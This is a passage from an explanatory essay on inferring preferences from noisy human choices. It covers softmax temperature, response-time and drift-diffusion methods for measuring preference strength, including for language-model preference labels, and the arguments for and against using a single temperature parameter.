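Fitting a softmax gives the same gap of 0.41 for both people. The first person meets the condition, so A is better for them. The second does not, because B leads 25 to 15 after one second. Those quick choices suggest that B sometimes seemed much better, which could outweigh A's more frequent but narrower wins, so the analyst should draw no conclusion about which option is better for this person.

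The condition assumes nothing about the shape of the noise except that it averages zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that softmax choosers always meet it for the option they prefer, provided that their response times depend on the gap as assumed. This holds even if random distractions slow some answers, as long as the distractions are unrelated to the choice.

If the noise is also symmetric, an analyst can use response times to rank two options that the person never compared directly. Suppose the person chooses C over A 80% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. For each pair, the analyst takes the response times from the trials where the person chose C and finds the one at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of trials in which they chose C. That is the 25th percentile against A and the 67th against B. If the time against A is longer, the person prefers C to A by less than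 they prefer C to B, so they prefer A to B.

Response times could be particularly useful for preference labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that annotators of language model outputs typically see each comparison only once, which makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a weak one. Even with many labels, large reward gaps are hard to tell apart. With a β of 1, people choose the better answer 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8, so nearly all the labels agree in both cases. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for one common type of reward model, the error of the usual method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

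The remedy uses a model in which evidence builds up randomly, at an average rate (the drift) equal to the value gap, until it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the boundaries at 1/2 and −1/2, and its choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. The gap therefore equals the average finishing point divided by the average response time. Raising the gap from 4 to 8 hardly changes the choices but cuts the average response time almost in half, from 0.120 to 0.062 in the model's units.

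All these methods measure the gap as the person saw it, so they help most with indifference and least with false beliefs and inattention. For example, the driver who thinks the 10-minute road is closed does not hesitate. How quickly a person chooses can also depend on whether they have just answered the same question, as in the repeated lotteries, or on how much further thought would help, as in chess.

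### The case for a single temperature

An analyst could reasonably object that separating the sources is too much trouble. A single temperature is easy to fit and needs little data. The maximum-entropy derivation adds no further assumption about how a person chooses from one set of options. Because overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, an unsure analyst can also pick a low value and let the evidence build up slowly.

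Richer models do not always predict much better. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, modelled inattention as a state that tends to last. In their model, a person stays engaged for a while, following an ordinary choice rule, then disengages for a while and chooses at random. They compared it with a model with a fixed lapse rate on four published datasets of choices by people and animals. The median improvement in fit ranged from 0.16% to 1.21%, and it was statistically significant at the group level in only two of the four datasets.

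*Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* left a lapse rate out of its model because adding one made predictions slightly worse, though the difference was smaller than its standard error. The model already had seven components for the inverse temperature, which left little noise for a lapse rate to explain. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* examined why a standard model fits people with low IQ scores less well, and attributed this to more random choices rather than to a pattern the model had missed.

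These results give good support for using the temperature to predict choices, but weaker support for using it to infer values, because a small change in fit can accompany a large change in what the parameters mean. In one of the two data sets where Li and colleagues found no significant improvement in fit, allowing for spells of inattention still raised the fitted β (p < 0.001). People's engaged choices looked less noisy once the model separated them from the disengaged ones. Nobody knows these people's true β, so the higher figure is not necessarily right, but an analyst who compared only the fits would have missed the difference. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* provides a clearer case against merging the sources, since its models needed both learning noise and choice noise to fit people's behaviour in every condition.

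Using a temperature is no longer a weak assumption once an analyst applies the same β to new options. In the ball-counting experiment, β did not carry over even to a different reward for the same task.

Using a temperature as a catch-all is easiest to defend when mistakes are independent and equally common in every comparison, and the analyst needs only to rank the options. Judging which of two people looks older comes close to meeting these conditions, and fitting a separate β for each worker barely helped on that task. A temperature may also be good enough when a program will act only in situations where it has watched people act, since it can do well there even if its estimate of the rewards is wrong.

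A low β provides much less protection than it seems to when people repeat the same mistake, because it only delays the wrong conclusion. With a β of 1, the analyst who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the driver liked the fast road changed their mind on the fourth day. With a β of 0.1, each slow trip multiplies the odds against the fast road by only 1.22, so the analyst reaches the same wrong conclusion on the 35th day.
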